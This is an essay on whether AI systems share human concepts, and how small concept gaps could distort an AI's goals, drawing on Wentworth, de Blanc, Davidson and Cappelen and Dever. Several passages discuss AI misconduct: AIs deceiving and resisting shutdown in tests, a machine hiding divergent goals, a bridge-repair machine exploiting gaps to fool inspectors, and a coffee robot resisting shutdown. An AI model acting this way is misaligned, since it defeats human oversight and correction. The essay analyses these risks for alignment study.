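Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to motives in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of the book's online companion, describes an AI driven by many motives that have little in common with human ones. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but produced people who want other things. Even wanting children differs slightly from wanting to pass on genes. The difference had little practical effect for most of human history, until contraception let people satisfy many of their evolved desires without having children.

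The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) and reconstructs it in three premises: present training methods will give AIs a messy set of strange drives; the world that such an AI would most want is worthless by human standards; and a superintelligent AI will be able to take over and bring that world about.

Carlsmith doubts that evolution is a close parallel to AI training. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them care about it directly. Language models already have concepts such as "helpful" and "honest" when developers begin to shape their behaviour, though he grants that the models may not care about helpfulness or honesty.

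Carlsmith also thinks the record of misbehaviour fits the strange-drives theory poorly. When AIs deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for reasons people could follow, such as finishing a task. As of November 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. That is some evidence against the theory, but researchers recognise familiar motives more easily than unfamiliar ones, and Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that a full understanding of current systems would reveal very strange motives.

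### If human concepts do not translate

Wentworth expects machines to share most human concepts, but he has also worked out what would follow if they don't. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* he compares two people's views of the world to two programs that are identical except for one setting, where a small difference can produce very different outputs. He guesses that he and Yudkowsky differ in this way over the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that most of their other disagreements about AI follow from that difference.

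He first takes an extreme case, in which human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the machine's, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. People then couldn't reliably get the machine to follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what their words mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own category of "humans", and might replace us with something that fit that category but needed fewer resources. Attempts to read its internal states would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations. A clever machine would also realise that its goals were going to diverge from ours, and would have a reason to hide them.

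Wentworth writes that a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the hypothesis. Together these figures imply roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster from this source alone, which is high for someone who expects the hypothesis to hold.

The extreme case is simpler than the one Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky expects, in which translations would exist but be long. The builders would then have to install a long and complicated concept very precisely, and they would probably make small mistakes. How bad this would be depends on how much harm a small mistake can do.

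Yudkowsky thinks more of the disagreement is about training. Even if a human concept had a short translation, he doubts that present training methods could reliably make it the machine's goal. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect them to either, and that his hopes rest mostly on other techniques. Shared concepts would therefore make it easier to give a machine the intended goal, but they would not be enough on their own.

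### Caring about things nobody observes

People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe. A parent who wants a child to be happy cares about the child's actual state, and a smile is only evidence of it. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this makes it hard even to define what it would mean for a machine to learn human values.

He models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. The model contains variables X, most of them latent, and a utility function u(X) that scores how good things are. The person picks the action a that maximises

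E[u(X) | do(a)]

which is the utility the person expects from doing a. The expectation comes from the person's own model, because u takes that model's variables as inputs. The raw light reaching the person's eyes isn't among the things u scores. The problem is to find out what those variables correspond to in the world, or in a machine's quite different model of it.

Some of the variables a person cares about may correspond to nothing. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. Other variables correspond to something, but the person will never learn their values. Someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere and never find out. People can also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their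 behaviour gives no evidence of how much those strangers matter to them.

Learning from people's judgements doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a machine asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but nothing in the pictures reveals it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds mass graves appear in news photographs, and the person ranks those low. The machine may conclude that people mind news of mass killings but not the killings themselves.

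One could ask the person to rank the machine's possible actions instead. But people can't foresee all the effects of a capable machine's actions, and their model may not include some of those actions at all. Someone from before modern science, for example, would have had trouble even describing genetic engineering.

A machine that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes about the world, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because some human variables clearly track patterns in the world. Even an agent with a very different model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. He later tried to make such matches precise with natural latents.

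Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, objects to imposing a method of translation from outside. He points out that a person has no reason to accept plans based on beliefs they don't trust. If a machine believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans would be unacceptable even if it had the person's utility function exactly right. People have also valued things that turned out not to exist, and Demski wants machines to handle such discoveries in the way people would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible, but the machine would have to understand correctly what people "would endorse on reflection", which is itself a human concept.

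*AGI Ruin* applies the difficulty to present training methods, which adjust a system according to its inputs, its outputs and some score. Yudkowsky knows of no way to use these methods to make a system's goal refer to particular things in the environment behind those signals. For instance, no test on webcam images can guarantee that the world is safe whenever the images pass. A system might still come to care about the right things, as people partly did, but its builders would have no dependable way to make that happen.

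### When an agent replaces its model of the world

Even if the builders tie a goal to the right variables, a capable agent will go on learning and may replace the model that contains them. Peter de Blanc calls the result an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that predicts better but in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so the old goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

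One possible solution is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

He tries instead to translate the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The old utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. To use U in the new model, he looks for a good map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over states of O₀. The agent can then score a new state by translating it back with φ and applying U.

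De Blanc's criterion is that each model should be able to stand in for the other. He uses a second map, ψ, which takes old states to new ones. For each action a, the agent starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model with φ, uses the old model to predict the result of a, and translates that result back with ψ. This should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations.

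In symbols, let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action a, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of the probabilities of each observation in each state. The agent looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over the columns of each table.

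De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches from random starting points matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the second new cell with the second old cell and the fourth new cell with the third old cell, and split the middle cell about evenly between those two old cells. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.

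The result is less clear for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second cell and 0.503 to the middle one. Perhaps the middle cell deserves half credit, but the criterion can't settle this, because it measures only how well the models predict each other. If a new model drops a distinction that makes no difference to the agent's observations, such as whether a distant stranger is happy, the map can only average over it. People care about many such distinctions, which is why the pointers problem arises.

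De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Stuart Armstrong later worked on the wider problem of extending a concept to situations it did not originally cover, under the name *concept extrapolation*. A 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, discusses whether there is only one right way to do this and whether it can be done at all.

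People seem to handle such changes fairly well. Sotala notes that physicists who learn that location may not be fundamental don't step out of sixth-floor windows. He explains that their rewards remain tied to experience, so a physicist who decided that food has no definite location would still get hungry. He hopes that a machine could likewise keep a goal tied to the model in which it first learned that goal. The explanation works well for hunger and falling, where a bad reinterpretation soon hurts, but less well for the welfare of people one will never meet, because no experience would reveal the mistake.

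### Ten situations in ten thousand

A small difference between two concepts can matter a great deal when one of them is part of a goal. Suppose a machine's task is to repair bridges, and its work could leave a bridge in any of 10,000 states. People and the machine agree on whether the bridge is repaired in 9,990 of them. In the other ten, fresh sealant covers a crack that still weakens the bridge. The machine counts the bridge as repaired in these states, but people who know about the crack do not. A real repair uses 10 units of resources, and covering the crack uses 1.

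Inspectors who compare the two concepts on randomly chosen states will find disagreement in about 0.1 per cent of them on average, and may well find none, so the machine will look like an excellent judge of repairs. A sample of 100 states misses all ten disputed ones about 90 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 misses them all about 35 per cent of the time.

If the machine then repairs each bridge as cheaply as it can, it covers the crack every time. With a budget of 1,000 units, it covers the cracks on 1,000 bridges without repairing any of them, when the same money would have paid for 100 real repairs. The machine's concept is wrong in only one state out of a thousand. The random check measured how often the concepts differ across all the states, but looking for the cheapest repair leads the machine to a state where they differ on every bridge.

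This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the disputed cases are cheap. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 states that the machine counts as repaired were genuine repairs and the other 10 were disputed. If costs were unrelated to whether a case was disputed, the cheapest state would be a disputed one only 1 per cent of the time.

There is some reason to expect disputed cases to be cheap, because a machine whose concept of repair leaves out a requirement, such as a sound beam, saves the cost of meeting it. The argument doesn't apply to a concept that is too narrow. A machine that didn't count some genuine repairs as repairs might waste money, but it wouldn't leave the bridge weak.

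The machine also has to be able to find the disputed cases, and has to give them full credit. Suppose it were unsure about them and gave each only 0.05 of the credit for a genuine repair. A disputed repair would then earn 0.05 credits per unit of cost, while a genuine one earns 0.1, so a machine with a fixed budget would choose genuine repairs. It would choose disputed ones only if their credit exceeded 0.1. Builders could therefore reduce the danger by making a machine cautious about unusual cases, as long as it could tell which cases were unusual.

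The example also assumes that nobody inspects the finished work. Inspectors who opened up the first bridge the machine chose to repair would find the problem at once, even though a thousand random comparisons might have missed it. Testing what an agent chooses is therefore much more informative than testing how it classifies. But inspectors must be able to recognise a bad result and see it before it does serious harm. Yudkowsky expects inspection of powerful systems to fail on both counts, because people couldn't foresee the consequences of the systems' plans and might not survive the first mistake.

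Carlsmith questions whether the machine has to optimise so hard. He accepts that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a worthless world. But he wants an AI that follows instructions and rejects dangerous options, and he thinks this tolerates more error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it disagrees with people about some odd pictures. Similarly, an AI's concept of a dangerous option might be good enough despite being strange in places, as long as it rules out the dangerous options the AI actually meets.

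In the bridge example, this would mean using the machine's concept to screen plans proposed by someone else. If the plans were proposed more or less at random, the screen would pass a disputed case about once in a thousand plans. But if the proposer was looking for cheap plans that would pass, the sealant would soon reappear. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this difficulty, in which an AI that has scruples but also long-term goals of its own may look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't rule out. His proposal is safest when no part of the system is searching for gaps in the screen.

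### Differences between people

People's concepts differ too, usually without disaster. After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say a couple was never married, while their neighbours say they were. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised this difficulty with Yudkowsky in the discussion of Wentworth's essay. He argued that two people must attach slightly different concepts to "be helpful", so by the same argument each should be a danger to the other, at least if one were far more powerful. Another reader replied that human brains share an architecture, so they differ less from one another than from a machine. Kokotajlo agreed that the differences would be larger with a machine, but asked how much difference is too much.

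The bridge example suggests that the number of disputed states does not by itself determine whether they do harm. Ten were enough to do harm when they were cheap and the machine was looking for the cheapest option. A thousand might do none if they were expensive or if nothing was searching for them.

Human experience fits this. Friends who disagree about what counts as helpful can complain when something goes wrong, and they rarely look for ways to exploit the disagreement. People with a strong incentive do. Tax advisers find arrangements that meet the legal definition of a loss even though nobody has lost money, and contractors find the cheapest work that satisfies the wording of a contract. Societies respond with courts and amended rules, which work because no adviser is powerful enough to ignore them. The comparison with people is therefore reassuring about machines that others can still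 correct, but much less so about a machine that nobody could stop.

### Predicting a judgement and sharing an aim

A capable machine should also be able to work out what people would say. Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the discussion, imagined telling an AI to optimise a company "in a way that we would accept". Whatever its own categories, the AI could correctly predict whether a person would find an outcome acceptable.

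Wentworth, arguing for a position he doesn't fully hold, replied with a thought experiment in which an AI models the whole world in terms of quantum fields. Its model includes people in a sense, since it can simulate the fields that make up a person and predict which sounds that person will make in answer to a question. But it never uses concepts such as *company* or *accept* in its own reasoning. Its goal must be in terms it does use, and those may match ours only in the situations that came up in training. No real machine could run such a simulation, and one with limited computing power would need summaries, some of which might resemble human concepts. The example shows only that accurate prediction doesn't logically require shared concepts.

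The distinction also matters for ordinary machines. The bridge-repairing machine might know that people wouldn't count a sealed crack as a repair. If its goal uses its own concept, that knowledge won't change which option it prefers, though it may help the machine hide the crack. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect a machine's goals to differ from what it knows people mean. Training can detect and correct wrong predictions of people's answers, but there is no error for it to correct when the machine's goal matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere.

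Builders could try to make the predicted judgement itself the goal, so that the machine would aim for whatever people would call repaired. The ten disputed states would then no longer count as repaired, as long as people knew about the cracks, but states that people wrongly approve would count. Suppose that in five further states the weakness lies so deep that inspectors pass the bridge, and that producing such a state takes 2 units. A machine that aims for approval using the fewest units will produce one of those states every time. Predicting inspectors' judgements better makes this worse, because the machine also predicts their errors better.

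Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, thinks ordinary engineering will catch many such failures. Developers routinely test models on cases held back from training, and a company whose product did badly on new cases would lose money until it fixed the problem. This is reasonable where somebody can eventually tell that the product did badly, as with a weak bridge. But people may never find out that an account of events is false if nobody else witnessed them.

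Builders who want sound bridges therefore need the machine to aim at soundness rather than at people's judgements of it, which are sometimes wrong. Bushnaq's argument gives some hope, because a machine that predicts people well probably represents both what they value and what they will say. Researchers who could read its internal states might find the variable for what people value and build the machine's goal around it. They would have to distinguish it from the variable for what people will say, although the two would agree in nearly every labelled case.

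## The view that a wholly foreign concept could not be recognised as one

The bridge-repairing machine disagrees with people about only a few cases, and we can say exactly which. Some people imagine a much larger difference, in which none of a machine's concepts match ours. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have good grounds for believing in such a case. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he points out that people describe foreign ways of thinking in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, though he held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too foreign to match up with English.

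Davidson was writing about people, but his argument concerns what it takes to find meaning in any behaviour, so it should apply to machines too. If he is right, either some of a machine's concepts translate into ours or we have no reason to think it has concepts at all.

### How an interpreter gets started

Davidson had described the method a year earlier, in "Radical Interpretation". Radical interpretation means working out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone. An interpreter can't find out what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson avoids this circularity by holding one of the two steady while studying the other.

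The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the steps of interpretation with an example from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" The interpreter notes that the speaker held this sentence true while a rabbit was in view. After many such observations, the interpreter concludes that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. The interpreter then makes a claim about the sentence's meaning, that "Gavagai!" is true when somebody says it if and only if that person can see a rabbit at the time.

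The last step works only if the speakers are usually right about rabbits. The interpreter therefore assumes that they reason consistently and believe roughly what the interpreter would believe in their place. Davidson calls this assumption *charity*, though he thinks interpreters have to make it because they could not begin without it.

Charity still leaves room for mistakes. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, a difference in usage is more likely. But the interpreter can weigh these explanations only because the two agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat.

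### Too many translations

Quine had used the rabbit to argue for a different claim, the *indeterminacy of translation*. He held that incompatible manuals for translating an unknown language could fit all the evidence equally well, and that there would be no fact about which was right. The evidence concerns whole sentences, but to translate new ones, a linguist has to divide the old ones into words and guess what each word contributes. "Rabbit" fits the evidence for "gavagai", but so does "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is in view the other is too. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but the word for "same" needs translating as well, and a manual using either translation of "gavagai" can be adjusted to fit the answer.

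Davidson agreed that several interpretations would fit, but drew the milder conclusion that they describe a single pattern in what the speaker says and does. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

Quine's problem is that a language has too many workable translations, whereas a wholly foreign language would have none. But his example also suggests that a linguist could miss a foreign concept because the translation "rabbit" works, which leaves no reason to look further. Davidson quotes Quine's remark that we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" when we translate. Someone studying a neural network has more evidence than Quine's linguist, because the network's activations might differ for rabbits and rabbit parts, although the activations need interpreting too.

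### Davidson's case against total failure

A *conceptual scheme* is a system of categories that supposedly organises experience. Davidson treats people as sharing a scheme if they can translate each other's languages. If people had a completely different scheme from ours, we could not translate any significant part of their language, and he asks how anyone could then tell that it was a language.

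Davidson thinks that any evidence that an activity can't be interpreted is also evidence that it isn't speech, but he doesn't want to make this true by definition. He therefore looks for a mark of language that doesn't depend on translation.

If a language is whatever organises the world, it must organise the things in the world, just as organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. To say that a foreign language organises the world differently, we have to say which things it groups together. If we recognise those things, we can already translate part of the language.

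Davidson examines the idea that a language is whatever fits experience, as a good theory does. He argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so a foreign scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". He denies that we understand what this means, relying on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence in it: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German. Nobody could write that half for a sentence in an untranslatable language, so Davidson concludes that we have no idea what it would be for such a sentence to be true.

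The appeal to Tarski is the weakest part of Davidson's argument. Tarski's requirement is a test for theories of truth that we write in our own language, and it doesn't follow that our language can state every truth. There were truths about electrons in 1600, although English speakers had no way to state them. Davidson could answer that English was able to grow. In that case, his conclusion rules out only concepts that no future version of our language could express, and it allows for any number of unfamiliar ones.

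Davidson's use of Tarski also fits badly with his own theory of meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski took translation for granted to define truth, whereas Davidson takes truth for granted to explain meaning. Davidson's approach therefore seems to require an understanding of truth that does not depend on translation.

His argument from the attribution of beliefs is stronger. To assert that perseverance keeps honour bright, a speaker must intend to be taken as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how an observer could attribute such a specific belief without translating the words. An observer might still have evidence that signals carry information, even if nobody can translate any of them. Two machines might, for example, exchange signals and then build a dam together, each bringing the parts the other lacks. But an observer who can see that the machines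 are building a dam has already begun to interpret them, so interpretation hasn't failed completely.

Davidson also considers a chain of translations in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and would start to doubt our understanding of their language. This reply is less convincing if we have already interpreted thousands of Saturnian sentences successfully, because that success would also support our reading of the Saturnian word for "translate". A machine that spoke good English could likewise give us evidence of concepts that English lacks, though its reports might be false.

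### Partial failure and scientific change

Davidson accepts that there can be gaps in a language that we mostly understand. One language may have a predicate with no match in another, and speakers of both can notice this because they talk about the same objects.

Davidson denies, however, that such gaps establish a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs. If a machine says that a bridge with a sealed crack is "repaired", it may mean something different by the word, or it may believe that sealed cracks are harmless. An interpreter can adopt either reading and adjust the rest of the interpretation to fit. Davidson thinks that no evidence can settle which reading is right, but evidence can make one much simpler. If the machine is shown that sealed bridges collapse, and it agrees but still calls them repaired, a difference in concepts is the better explanation. The distinction matters to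 the builders because new information would correct a false belief but could leave a different concept unchanged.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that whole theories could fail to translate, and he called the theories on either side of a scientific revolution *incommensurable*. In a 1970 passage that Davidson quotes, Kuhn says that words such as *force*, *mass* and *element* survive the revolution but apply to nature differently. Davidson answers that Kuhn brilliantly explains the older science in modern terms, so the scientists on either side may be "only words apart".

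This is a good answer to the claim that nothing translates. But historians usually explain an earlier theory in terms of a later one, and Davidson sets aside the possibility that translation works better in one direction. A physicist today can explain what Newton meant by "mass", but Newton's contemporaries couldn't have stated what relativity means by it, as Cappelen and Dever suggest, though they could perhaps have learned the new physics. If a machine's science were more advanced than ours, we would be in the same position as Newton's contemporaries.

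### Truths that people could never grasp

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson makes what exists depend on what we are able to think. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs the objection as follows. Some people have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and can never grasp certain truths. Other beings might be as far ahead of us as we are of these people. We can say that such beings would know truths we cannot grasp, because saying so requires only general ideas like existence and truth, not the concepts those truths involve.

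Edward replies that Nagel explains why this picture is natural but never addresses Davidson's reason for rejecting it, the appeal to Tarski. He also thinks Davidson can accept much of the picture, since Davidson denies only that there are truths English couldn't express. A child who knows the rules of chess might see a player resign and hear the players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation but can't follow it, and tests show that the child never will. Superior beings might similarly know truths that we could express in English but never understand.

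This defence may save Davidson's thesis, but it won't help anyone read a machine's aims. A translation that ran to a million pages of ordinary English would satisfy Davidson but be too long for anyone to use.

### Languages with a different structure

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, thinks that languages quite unlike ours are possible. In *AI and Alien Languages*, he reserves the word "alien" for languages that differ from ours in structure. The sentences of an alien language might have parts that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else familiar, or the language might describe the world without using anything that is true or false. Strange predicates wouldn't make a language alien in this sense, even if people would struggle to learn them. An example of a strange predicate is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed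 before some future date, or blue and not so observed. A machine might use predicates like this. In a 2024 handout, *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund adds that the structural difference must come from extra resources, so a language isn't alien just because it lacks some of ours.

Matti Eklund's main argument that there could be languages unlike the familiar ones is to ask "why not?" and to reply to particular reasons for thinking them impossible. *Alien Structure*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2024 book of the same name, quotes him asking whether it wouldn't be a miracle if every possible language were among the familiar ones. This is a fair reason to think that others are possible, but it gives no way to recognise one.

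Eklund acknowledges that anyone can invent strings of symbols and pair them with situations, but that something more may be needed for the strings to represent those situations. A language may also be only superficially strange. "Mortal senile wise" isn't an English sentence, but a community could easily use it to say that something is mortal, senile and wise. One test would be whether users understand each sentence by silently turning it into a familiar form. If they do, the strangeness is superficial. Eklund isn't sure he accepts this test.

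Noam Chomsky holds, controversially, that people learn language with the help of inborn structures made for it. Neural networks use general methods of learning, so if Chomsky is right, a language that AI systems developed for themselves might not share the structure of human languages. Eklund gives this as a reason to consider AI, but he presents it as speculation and grants that a network trained on English can learn to use English sentences with their usual structure.

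*How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) argues that human language can represent anything that an alien language can. Suppose angels use the word "flurg", and an English speaker stipulates that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund answers that the speaker can now refer to the thing but doesn't represent it as the angels do, because "F" doesn't display its structure. The article replies that almost any symbol can display structure under a suitable convention. In the letter A, for example, the crossbar could stand for Socrates, the inverted V for wisdom, and the joining of the two for Socrates being wise.

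The article proposes instead that a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that people don't use for familiar languages. People might then know as a fact what each sentence means, but be unable to understand it just by hearing it, because of a limit in their minds rather than in their vocabulary.

### When the interpreter meets a machine

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why radical interpretation might fail on an AI system. One is that we might see that the system has beliefs and desires and sorts objects into categories, yet have no categories of our own that sort them the same way. Davidson could accept this as a local gap, since we would still recognise the objects.

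Cappelen and Dever consider the other reason more important. Davidson's method looks for beliefs, desires and rational action, and an AI system may have none of these. It may have only states that resemble beliefs, and nothing like desires. On Davidson's view there would then be nothing to interpret. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's words would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude instead that Davidson's method was too closely modelled on human beings. A diagnostic system may have no desires, but people built it to serve their own, and an interpreter might start from those.

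### Matching foreign contents or acquiring them

If a machine's contents have no exact translation, people can still look for contents of their own that correspond to them. Cappelen and Dever call this *bridging*. Sometimes similarity is enough. The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name, and that they communicate because the senses they attach are similar. Sometimes the contents overlap, as when a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows.

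Bridging is harder when the contents are of different kinds. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it. But "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, and a listener can treat one as the other without much trouble. Cappelen and Dever suggest matching contents by the job they do, such as explaining what someone does next. They call the result *communication\**, with an asterisk, because the two sides still don't share a content.

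The alternative is *integration*, in which people acquire the machine's contents. Suppose a system flashes a red light at certain objects, and people coin the word "gloobish" for whatever those objects have in common. They could define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is *semantic deference*, because deferring to the system is part of what the word means. Such a definition is easy to give but achieves little, just as someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek and still not know the language.

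Under *metasemantic deference*, the system only determines which property the word stands for. If the system in fact detects property P, "gloobish" means P. Had the system been wired so that the light flashed at potholes, potholes would have been gloobish under semantic deference, but not under metasemantic deference, where "gloobish" already means P.

Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference but aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and a machine may have none. Outsiders may also be unable to join the machine's language by deferring. If its words get their meaning from causal contact with other users, people could join by interacting with the system. If the words get their meaning from conventions of trust and truthfulness, joining may be impossible, because the machine may be unable to take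 part in a convention.

Even when people successfully defer to others for a word's meaning, they may be unable to use the concept. Many people mean elms by "elm" because botanists do, but can't tell an elm from a beech. So besides new words for machine concepts, people need some way to learn how to apply them.

### The talking rock

If a machine's states can have meaning in a way very unlike ours, it isn't obvious what would rule out meaning in anything else. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, follows no conventions and has never learned a word. Alex replies that these are human ways of having meaning, and that a rock's meaning comes from the position of its quartz crystals.

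They answer with an analogy to recessions. A society without money or banks could be in a recession if its members bartered much less than before, but everyone needing a haircut would not count as one. We can tell the difference because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. Similarly, if a state's content is the set of conditions under which it is true, then whatever gives the state that content must help explain why it is true in some situations and false in others, which a fixed arrangement of crystals can't do.

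This answer is unavailable if the machine's contents have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever then turn to what contents are for. They imagine an AI system that helps to run the world economy, whose outputs supposedly mean probability distributions over strategies in certain games. The evidence is that the system plays such games internally and against other systems, and that stock markets react to its outputs in certain ways. This may connect the outputs to the distributions, but it isn't enough to make the distributions their *meaning*. We attribute contents to people partly to judge whether they act and reason well. The system's builders likewise judge it by how well it guides the economy and adjusts itself to do so, whereas nothing the rock does can be judged better or worse by what Alex says it means. If attributing the distributions makes the best sense of the system's performance,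 they serve as its contents.

Requiring a shared role rules out the rock, but it concedes a lot to Davidson. He requires shared beliefs and distinctions, while Cappelen and Dever require only that a machine's states play a role like that of our thoughts. If the states played no such role, Cappelen and Dever would also have trouble telling the machine's contents from crystals. They propose looking for similarities at more and more general levels, with no limit in principle. Eklund objects that this makes every fact about meaning depend on a further one without end, and he would prefer a single general theory of meaning for all languages. Such a theory would also have to explain why the rock means nothing.

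Total untranslatability therefore remains possible in principle, but if a system had nothing in common with us, nobody would have a reason to say it had concepts. Local gaps are much easier to establish. In Cappelen and Dever's case of the falling lifespans, the system might use its unnamed factor to predict deaths that no doctor foresaw. This would be good evidence that the factor was real before anyone could say what it was, because people would already understand "patient" and "death". Davidson's argument does not limit the number of such gaps or ensure that the concepts we share with a machine include the ones that define its goals.

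### A rule against harm

Cappelen and Dever consider a machine that lacks an especially important concept, such as harm. In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed a law that no robot may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. Builders can't give exactly this law to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. Cappelen and Dever infer that people must settle whether a machine's concepts are foreign before they can think about aligning its goals with their own. That is too strong, since builders can limit what a system is able to do, or let people veto its plans, without knowing how it thinks about harm.

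They don't think a missing concept makes the law useless. Builders could look for a concept the machine does have that is suitably related to harm, check whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept means, and consider what role the distinction between flourishing lives and other lives plays for us.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system has a category, K, that it learned from records of patients' later health. K looks like a promising substitute for harm because it depends partly on how well people's lives went. But K may leave out humiliation, or a deception the patient never discovers, because neither appears in the records. A rule against causing K would then permit both. If either saved money, a system told to cut costs might choose it, much as the bridge-repairing machine chose the sealant. K may also have the wrong role, since people treat harm as a reason to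 stop, while the system may have used K only to predict who would return to hospital.

Builders could instead give the machine our concept. With semantic deference, its word "harm" would mean "whatever people call harm", so harm that people failed to notice would not count. With metasemantic deference, the word would mean harm itself, including harm that everyone overlooked. Builders want the second, but they would need to know what makes a machine's word take its meaning from ours. They would also have to teach the machine to recognise harm, or it could be like someone who has promised never to cut down an elm but can't tell an elm from a beech.

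## Whether an intention stays meaningful when its concepts are not ours

If the hospital's scheduling system began acting to keep K low, it would be aiming at something, whatever K turned out to cover. Some researchers find this unsurprising because they hold that an intention belongs to the agent, so its content depends on how that agent models the world. Others tie intentions more closely to the people who attribute them, or doubt that the word applies to machines at all.

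### What an agent acts for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of the agent's own model. They mean the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when someone writes with the intention of finishing a paper. By their informal test, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

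The test separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire. If the insurance money were coming anyway, he wouldn't. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. (Lawyers sometimes count near-certain side effects as indirectly intended, but this definition leaves them out.)

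Under this test, means to an end count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off too early. If one of these steps were sure to happen without the robot's help, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them, including resisting shutdown.

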